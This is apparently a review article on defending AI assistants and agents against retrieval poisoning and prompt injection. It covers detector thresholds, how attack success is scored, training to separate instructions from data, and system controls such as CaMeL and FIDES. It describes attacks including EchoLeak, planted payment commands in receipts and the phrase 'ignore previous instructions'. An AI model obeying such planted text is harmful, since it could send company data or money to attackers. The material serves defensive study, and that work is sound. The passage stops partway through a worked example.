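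Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in deployment. A low miss rate means little without that figure. On financial documents, for example, Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's clustering missed only 0.9% of the poisoned passages but removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

Removing even a small share of legitimate passages matters when only one passage contains the answer. RAGuard removed about 6% of legitimate passages in the test with PoisonedRAG's own text. If it removed the same share of the expenses company's policy passages, about 60 of every 1,000 questions that depend on a single passage would lose their only evidence, even without an attack.

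These tests use only 40 questions for each combination of documents and attack, and most of the defences are the researchers' own versions. The finding about the copied question is more reliable than the exact rates, because anyone can see the question in PoisonedRAG's code.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A detector usually gives each passage a suspicion score and removes passages that score above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance as the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold.

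Suppose clean passages score about 0.01, poisoned ones about 0.99, and the detector removes anything above 0.5. An attacker then lengthens the poisoned passages, which lowers their scores to 0.2. The detector no longer removes any of them, but the AUROC is still 1 because every poisoned passage still scores higher than every clean one.

A detector that Kumar and Sahaym built had a similar problem. In their medical test, the poisoned passages were much shorter than the honest ones, and the detector had learned to treat short passages as poisoned. When they padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with shuffled words, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the share of poisoned passages that the detector missed rose from zero to 98.6%. When they rebuilt the detector without using length, it missed 2.6%.

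A company can partly fix this kind of failure without any poisoned examples. It runs the detector on its own clean passages and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. In the medical test, a threshold with that false-positive rate would have cut the miss rate from 98.6% to 32.1%.

Deleting the copied question from the poisoned passages lowered RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758. Many poisoned passages then looked less suspicious than clean ones, so changing the detection threshold would not have solved the problem. At a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, RAGuard would still have missed 79.6% of poisoned passages.

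### What attack success rate leaves out

In tests of RAG defences, an attack usually counts as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer as a string. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to every question: with and without poison, each with and without the defence. This let them see which answers a defence had changed, and in which direction.

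An adapted version of TrustRAG was tested on 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one poisoned passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without the defence, because the defence removed it from 20 responses and added it to 20 others.

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed pairs. Sixteen of the 20 apparent successes were real, but only 6 of the 20 apparent failures were. In the other 14, the assistant had mentioned the attacker's answer to question or reject it. If an expenses assistant replied "one document says €400, but this conflicts with the policy", string matching would count the reply as a successful attack, even though the assistant had done what the company wants.

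The choice of scoring rule can therefore change which defence looks best. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, string matching counted 46 successful attacks against the TrustRAG version and 42 against a version of RobustRAG. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the counts were 7 and 20. However, the judge could not determine whether 139 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to unpoisoned questions in that set were correct, so the defence may have reduced successful attacks by giving vaguer answers.

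Warning the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made it endorse the false claim more often. By the judge's count, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 per 100 questions on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

The number of poisoned passages also matters. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores. With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 responses that would have contained the attacker's answer. With five per question, neither stopped any of the 96 such responses. A single poisoned passage stands out from the legitimate passages retrieved with it, but when poisoned passages fill the results, there are no legitimate ones to compare them with. Clustering can miss a single poisoned passage because it needs several similar passages to find a group.

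### Different ways of reading the same store

An assistant's design can matter as much as an added filter. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, planted one CorruptRAG passage for each of 921 questions and compared four RAG designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The attack success rates below cover only the questions that each design answered correctly before the attack.

| Design | How it uses passages | Correct without poison | Attack success rate |
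|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Reads the top ten once | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Agent | Searches as often as it chooses | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies discuss their answers | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | Writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 24.4% |

The recursive model's result is hard to interpret because Korn did not test the designs with equal amounts of text. The model may reason better about conflicts, or the poisoned passage may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. The recursive model also took a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for ordinary RAG.

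The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when no passages were poisoned. Korn's version differed from the original, which may explain part of this. Judged on attack success alone, the debate design would have ranked level with the agent, which is far more useful.

Letting the assistant search repeatedly seems the most worthwhile of the four. It also helps with ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated page. When a plainly written false passage reached the model, the agent repeated the error on 14.9% of questions, against 49.3% for ordinary RAG. However, Korn used only questions for which the store's top ten results included a correct passage. If someone has edited the only policy that states the dinner limit, further searches will not find the old figure.

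### GuardRAG

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, offer a recent clustering defence that needs no training and no extra calls to a language model. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. Each group of three or more gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) × tightness

GuardRAG removes the group of passages with the highest score and gives the rest to the model. With five poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, it cut the attack success rate on Llama-2-13B from 77% to 6%, compared with 48% under ReliabilityRAG.

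Jiao and colleagues answer some of the criticisms of earlier work. They report that GuardRAG removed at most 10% of honest passages on average in the main attack tests and 11.4% in a separate test without poison. They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and chose passages that would not form a tight group, and this attacker succeeded 23% of the time.

The researchers also score attacks by string matching, so their attack success rates may include answers that reject the false claim. Their main tests use three or five poisoned passages that support one another, which is the pattern GuardRAG is designed to find. GuardRAG never removes a group smaller than three, so a single poisoned passage will normally remain. If three unpoisoned passages form a tight group, GuardRAG will remove those instead.

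This could easily happen in a company, where the policy, the handbook and the claim form may all give the dinner limit in similar words. In a test with paraphrased honest passages and no poison, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the passages, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The repetition that protects the right answer in a vote would make GuardRAG more likely to delete that answer. A company should test the two methods together on its own documents before combining them.

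### What a buyer should ask for

A supplier's headline attack success rate leaves most of these problems out. The expenses company could ask for the following measurements.

| Measurement | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| Results with one, three and five poisoned passages among ten | Some defences fail on one, others on five |
| How many poisoned passages contain the exact question, and how their lengths compare with honest ones | A filter may be detecting how the test was made |
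| Results after removing each of those differences, with the share of passages still retrieved | A passage that the system no longer retrieves is not an attack |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in the product | A good AUROC can accompany a useless threshold |
| Answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without the defence | Shows new errors, refusals and lost correct answers |
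| Attack success judged by whether the answer endorses the false claim, with a sample checked by people | String matching counts rejections as successes |
| Results against an attacker who knows the defence | Attackers can adapt to a published method |
| Time, model calls and passages read per answer | A slower design may owe its result to reading more text |

The supplier should also say how many questions it used. If none of 100 attacks succeeded, the true rate could still be about 3%.

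The company has to run two further tests itself, because they depend on its documents. It should take a few hundred real questions and count how many are answered in only one passage, since voting cannot protect those. It should then change a limit in a test copy of the travel policy, as it would for a genuine update, and check that the assistant gives the new figure.

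## Separating instructions from data inside the model

A poisoned passage may contain a command, such as the line telling assistants to approve every claim from cost centre 4410. If the passage gets past the filters, the harm depends on whether the model obeys the command. Developers have tried several ways to make models read such text without obeying it. These methods make attacks much less likely to succeed, but none is guaranteed to work, and some make models drop harmless text that looks like an instruction.

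### One sequence of tokens

Before the expenses assistant answers, software joins the company's standing instructions, the employee's question, the policy passages and the receipt's text into one sequence of tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token in a single table, so the word "approve" starts with the same embedding whether it came from the company or from a stranger's receipt. Later layers mix information from all the tokens.

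Databases had a similar weakness. If a program built a command in SQL, the usual database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor could type text that the database would run as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends a command with a gap in it, such as "find the employee named ?", and supplies the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

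In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists for language models. Parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. David C advises companies to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to be wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword a command.

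### Delimiters and role labels

The simplest defence is to mark the data. A developer can put tags around a receipt and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only. Most suppliers also provide role labels, which mark text as coming from the system's operator, the user or a tool. A company can use both with a hosted model at almost no cost.

Warnings in the prompt can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that carried out tasks on a computer, with malicious instructions planted in places such as files and program output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. On a subset where attacks often worked, defensive instructions in the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models became worse at their ordinary tasks. Separate classifiers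 designed for chat safety left the success rate at about 44%. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the newest ones.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call delimiters and role labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which role label surrounded a piece of text. Each text appeared under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. But when text written like a user's message carried a tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The models seem to use a label as one clue to the source of a text, and writing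 style can outweigh it.

### Training on separate channels

*StruQ* and *SecAlign*, both from 2024, train the model to respect the labels. In *StruQ* (2024), software puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of the input, and the model learns from examples to answer only the instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) adds a comparison between a good and a bad reply. Suppose the instruction is "State the total on this receipt", and someone has added "Name three Spanish rivers" to the receipt. The good reply, y₊, gives the total, and the bad reply, y₋, names rivers. Training reduces

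loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one.

StruQ and SecAlign are less effective than early results suggested. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested both methods on more varied tasks. Attacks with automatically optimised wording succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ and, on one of two benchmarks, 72% of the time against SecAlign. Both figures were below 5% in the original tests. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt.

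SecAlign also made some models worse at completing tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and the share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's. *Meta-SecAlign* moves about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and uses the original model's own replies as training answers.

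With these changes, training did much less damage. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. In a separate test on the 70-billion-weight Llama, optimised attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% without the defence.

A company that runs its own model can download a Meta-SecAlign model or do the training itself. Training the larger Llama took seven hours on eight high-end graphics chips. A company that uses a hosted model depends on what its supplier has done. Chen and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025, along with any hidden defences their suppliers had added. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. But when the researchers planted unrelated, harmless requests in documents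 and tried six versions of each, at least one version worked for 52.6% of the requests with GPT-5 and 74.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. A supplier's good result on agent attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how its model behaves when it summarises documents.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

An instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI researchers proposed the idea in 2024, and OpenAI now ranks the system message first, followed by the developer, the user and tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the replies that all higher-ranked sources allow, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the next source. Then

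Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the developer says to answer in English and the user asks for two sentences, the model writes two English sentences. If the user asks for French, the model ignores that request.

As written, this rule has a gap, because a lower-ranked instruction counts whenever no higher-ranked one conflicts with it. If the company's instructions do not mention cost centre 4410, an order in a retrieved document to approve that centre's claims conflicts with nothing. A company that relies on the hierarchy should therefore state in its own instructions that orders in retrieved documents and receipts have no authority, and should pass such text to the model as tool results, never as part of the user's message.

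Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. A second model wrote conflicting instructions and refined them against GPT-5-Mini as it improved. Short programs checked whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked source. The tasks were easy, such as never revealing a PIN, so that a failure would reflect the conflict and not a lack of ability. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) goes further by using programs to write both the preferred and the rejected replies.

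Training raised the average share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini handled correctly across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, offering bonuses for success and letting them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when another copy of the trained model checked the replies. Training slightly lowered the model's scores for how much users would like its answers.

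Companies that use a hosted model can benefit most easily from this kind of training, because the supplier has already done it. They still have to test the model on their own documents, since most of these measurements come from the supplier.

### Extra tokens and rotated embeddings

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that puts five new tokens in front of a model's input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The tokens do not correspond to any words, and training adjusts only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all, until the model tends to ignore instructions in the data. A developer can leave the tokens out when all the text comes from a trusted source, and the model then behaves exactly as before.

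On the largest test, which covered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time with the tokens and more than 11% of the time with three other defences that leave the weights unchanged. Optimised attacks still succeeded 48.8% of the time with the tokens, compared with 95.2% without them. Training the tokens requires access to the weights, so a company using a hosted model can have the tokens only if the supplier makes and releases them.

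Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed how the model represents data from the start. Trusted software tells the model which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and changes

(a, b) to (−b, a)

"Approve" in a receipt therefore has a different embedding from "approve" in the company's instructions. An attacker cannot undo the rotation by typing a fake label, because the software controls what is rotated. The model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

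The researchers fine-tuned six models of up to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 examples that contained no attacks. The models became better at telling instructions from data, and on one set of attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% with ordinary embeddings to 4.9% with rotated ones. On two harder sets, it fell from about 45% to 28% on one and 36% on the other. When the researchers gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings again, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself made the model more resistant. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, gave little or no improvement on these attacks.

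A company can use ASIDE only if it has the model's weights and can change the software that runs the model. Zverev and colleagues tested only single requests, so their results do not show how well the separation would work in an agent that reads dozens of tool results.

### Whether separation can be perfect

Pant, Lohani and Kumar argued in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) that no defence inside an ordinary model can prevent every prompt injection. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no built-in way to separate them, and decide whether to refuse a request or use a tool. By their definition, a secure model bases these decisions on what the untrusted text means, so rewording the text without changing its meaning must leave the probability of each decision exactly the same.

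Their argument begins with how well anyone could tell from a model's internal activity whether a piece of text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns of activity and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The formula is standard, but it implies errors only if the patterns overlap, and Pant and colleagues assume that they do in the layers that matter.

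Their evidence for the assumption is weak. They point out that the same words occur in instructions and data, but a model processes the whole sequence, including the role labels. If software prevents a receipt from containing a genuine label, the labels mark exactly where the receipt begins and ends. They also measured the distance between activity patterns for 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts in one Llama model. This statistic can be small even for patterns that never overlap, so it cannot establish the assumption. Ye and colleagues' finding that models mistake one role for another supports the assumption better, at least for the models they tested.

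Pant and colleagues next point out that untrusted text affects the model's decisions. This must be true of any useful model, since an assistant could not assess the claim if the receipt had no effect on its decision.

Finally, they argue that a text can be rewritten in unlimited ways but training covers only a limited number of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This is sound, but they then conclude that the model fails on some rewritten text, which does not follow. A calculator tested on only a thousand sums may still get every other sum right.

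A model could also meet the definition of security while obeying every planted command, however worded. Another could fail it without ever obeying one, just because it was slightly more likely to refuse a claim written in capitals. So prompt injection might still be preventable even if no model could meet the definition.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that training and testing on examples cannot by themselves guarantee security. It doesn't establish how often a well-trained model would fail, or whether someone could prove a model secure in another way. Pant and colleagues exclude designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and designs in which software outside the model authorises actions. They also say that ASIDE provides the separation they call for. ASIDE does give data a label that an attacker can't forge, but nothing forces the later layers to treat the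 labelled text as data, and ASIDE models still followed many planted instructions.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) describes a similar limit for software that rewrites prompts before they reach a model. If the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every output safe, because some prompts on the border between safe and unsafe must pass through unchanged. The result does not cover software that blocks one prompt and accepts a nearly identical one, or methods that change the model itself.

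*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats provable separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, including whether anyone could build a model with this property at a reasonable cost. Even perfect separation would not be enough, because an agent can copy an attacker's bank details into a payment request, or rely on a false limit for dinner expenses, without following any instruction from the attacker.

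### The cost to harmless text

Ordinary documents often contain instructions. A travel policy tells employees to keep receipts, and a hotel's email may ask the company to pay by Friday. An assistant asked to translate that email should translate the request without obeying it. Most tests of defences measure only whether the model obeyed, so a model that silently omits the request scores as well as one that translates it.

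Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases that distinguish these outcomes. One asks the model to list the universities named in a text, into which someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the planted question answers "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

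| Defence | Followed the planted question | Ignored it | Treated it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because a reply can both answer the question and treat it as data, and some replies fit none of the columns.

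Every defence made the model ignore more text. DefensiveTokens and Meta-SecAlign were almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens dropped the planted question twice as often. A company that compared only attack success rates would miss this difference.

Hermon and colleagues conclude that no model or defence achieved both high security and high fidelity. They define fidelity as the share of cases where the model did not ignore the planted question. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% and its Meta-SecAlign version 71.0%, but these scores include cases where the model obeyed the question. The undefended model treated the question as data in only 57.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the defended one. Meta-SecAlign therefore made the model ignore the question more often, but also made it handle the question correctly more often.

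Commercial models made the same kind of mistake. In a smaller test with 252 agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never used the attacker's tool, but in 27% to 47% of cases they left out planted text that they should have treated as data. Undefended Llama models left out such text even more often, so defences can't be the only cause.

Further training can get the model to process some of the text it would otherwise ignore. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller Meta-SecAlign model to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, which the new training did not include, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it in less than 1%. These tests used only attacks that were fixed in advance.

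How much text a company can afford to lose depends on the task. Hermon and colleagues work this out for a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious sentence. Dropping it is cheaper on average if the probability that it is an attack exceeds

cost of losing harmless text / (cost of losing harmless text + cost of a successful attack)

If a successful attack on the expenses assistant would cost €1,000 and losing a harmless sentence would cost €10 of staff time, the assistant should drop any sentence with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack. If the same company uses a model to translate contracts, and an attack would cost €10 but a lost sentence €1,000, the model should drop only sentences with more than about a 99% chance. The company could reasonably use a strict setting for claims and a looser one for translation, provided the translation model has no access to the payment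 tool.

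## Separating untrusted data from actions

Training does not guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden instruction in a receipt, but software outside the model can still apply the company's rules and refuse the payment the model requests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that an agent's model should be restricted the way a phone restricts an app. Android keeps each app out of other apps' files without first determining whether the app is malicious. Similarly, a component called a reference monitor would check every action an agent requests against a written policy, and the agent could not bypass it.

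The paper argues against relying on the model alone because everyday language is ambiguous, so a model can misjudge what its user authorised, and because a change in the input can alter its decision. People can read and analyse written rules, and tightening a rule never allows an action that the old rule blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the emails and files of the employee who uses it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit the flaw by sending the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the instructions in the email. Its answer then made the employee's software send the confidential material in a request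 to an outside server, without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links in answers and a list of approved servers, but the attack got past all three. It relied on one system being able to read outside text, read internal files and send data out of the company, and removing any one of these abilities would have stopped it.

The security company Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. The paper also describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. In that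 attack, the outgoing request came from the supplier's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

### A gateway in front of the model

Some defences also run outside the model but check the prompt instead of the action. In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that ranks the parts of a prompt by source, much as an instruction hierarchy does. It searches the lower-ranked parts for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for text that imitates a higher-ranked source. It then forwards the prompt, removes the imitation or blocks the request.

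The gateway stopped all 100 attacks in the researchers' own test and let through all 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. But Alam and colleagues warn that the test was small and the attacks were not varied. Like any filter for known phrases, the gateway can miss a reworded command. The model's tool calls also don't pass through it, so it cannot stop a payment.

The name comes from control-flow integrity, a technique that keeps a running program to its intended sequence of steps. A fixed plan does something similar for an agent.

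### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. In the strictest, the model picks from a short list of prepared actions and never sees the results. This suits a helpdesk bot that sends people to the right settings page, but not an assistant that has to read receipts.

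The plan-then-execute design allows more. The model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls, which software then carries out. If someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the list has two steps: read the calendar, then email the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it cannot add a third step or change the address, because the model finished the list before the software opened the calendar.

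A second design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as ACCOUNT, and the privileged model can write "pay ACCOUNT" without receiving the answer itself. An instruction in the untrusted text may still cause the quarantined model to give a wrong answer.

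Asking a model narrow questions about untrusted data limits how wrong its answers can be. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only "invoice" or "not an invoice", the worst an attacker can do with a malicious file is get it included, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice.

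### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, combines the two models with a record of where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program line by line, calling tools and passing untrusted text to the quarantined model as the program specifies. It labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its arguments and these labels.

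One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues use for payments is

send money → payee not tainted and amount not tainted

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or if the software computed it from a value that did.

CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the program before it runs. It checks every path the program could take and sends any path that breaks a rule back to the planning model for correction. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

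These designs depend on the software never losing track of a label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. They built a language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that labels follow values through every program written in it. The proof does not cover the company's decisions about which sources to trust.

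### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that checks trust labels at each tool call. FIDES lets the agent choose one step at a time, so it does not need a complete program at the start. As with stored summaries, a result built from several sources takes the lowest trust label among them.

On its own, that rule would block every payment after the agent had read one outside email. FIDES therefore stores the email's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the conversation stays trusted. The company can then set a separate rule for each argument of a tool call. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept a message based on a web search.

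Sometimes the agent has to know what the text contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES can have an isolated model read the text and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. A company could let the agent act on such answers but not on free text.

### Results on AgentDojo

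AgentDojo tests agents on 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Attackers plant text in the emails, files and other data that the agent has to read. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a basic agent on GPT-4o, with and without label checks. They read through the attacks scored as successful in AgentDojo and discounted those scored incorrectly.

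| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Label checks stopped every attack on both agents, and hiding untrusted text made it possible to complete some of the tasks the checks had blocked. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on the travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

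The zeros show that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

CaMeL has been just as secure in later tests, but the loss in completed tasks has been larger. When Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them without its rules and 37.5% with the rules. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though it did not stop every attack. Some of CaMeL's losses may come from adapting it to someone else's test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, notes that the planning model must be given the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must first document those formats.

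Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with its label checks on. With only 16 tasks, each run three times, its lead over CaMeL without rules could be chance, but the gap between 75% and 37.5% is less likely to be. Randori first practises on invented data, where mistakes do no harm, until its program works. The program can declare in advance that it will accept a particular untrusted value, a step called endorsement. Because the model writes the program before seeing any real data, an attacker cannot use text in that data to request the endorsement.

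Attacks against Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing endorsement blocked the attack but also made the task impossible when the file was genuine.

They also worked out which attacks each part of the design stops. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. A fixed plan stops nearly all of these without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contains the kind of call that the attacker wants, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the call's arguments.

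### Poisoned arguments

AgentDojo's standard attacks plant instructions, which recent models mostly ignore. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.2% of these attacks worked on an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence. They then wrote 108 attacks that contain no instructions. Each makes the agent mistake an attacker's text for reliable data, such as the name of an email's sender, so the agent carries out the user's task with false information.

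| Defence | Success rate of false-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Fixed plan | 40.7% |
| Two models, without label checks | 25.0% |
| Limits on tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, normal label checks | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict label checks | 0% |

CaMeL's normal checks did so badly because a bug removed labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent.

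The results weaken the argument that better models will make outside checks unnecessary, because GPT-5.2 had learned to ignore instructions in data but still had to use the data itself.

### One receipt, two attacks

Suppose an employee uploads a hotel receipt showing €180 still to pay, and asks the expenses assistant to check it and pay the hotel. An attacker has replaced the hotel's bank account number on the receipt with their own and added an instruction in white type to pay a further €2,000 to the same account.

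An unprotected agent reads the whole receipt into its context. If the model follows the hidden line, it requests two payments and the company loses €2,180. If the model ignores the line, it still sends €180 to the attacker.

With a fixed plan, the privileged model sees only the employee's request and writes three steps:

1. Have the quarantined model extract the hotel's name, the amount and the bank account from the receipt.
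2. Look up the nightly limit in the travel policy.
3. If the amount is within the limit, pay it to that account.

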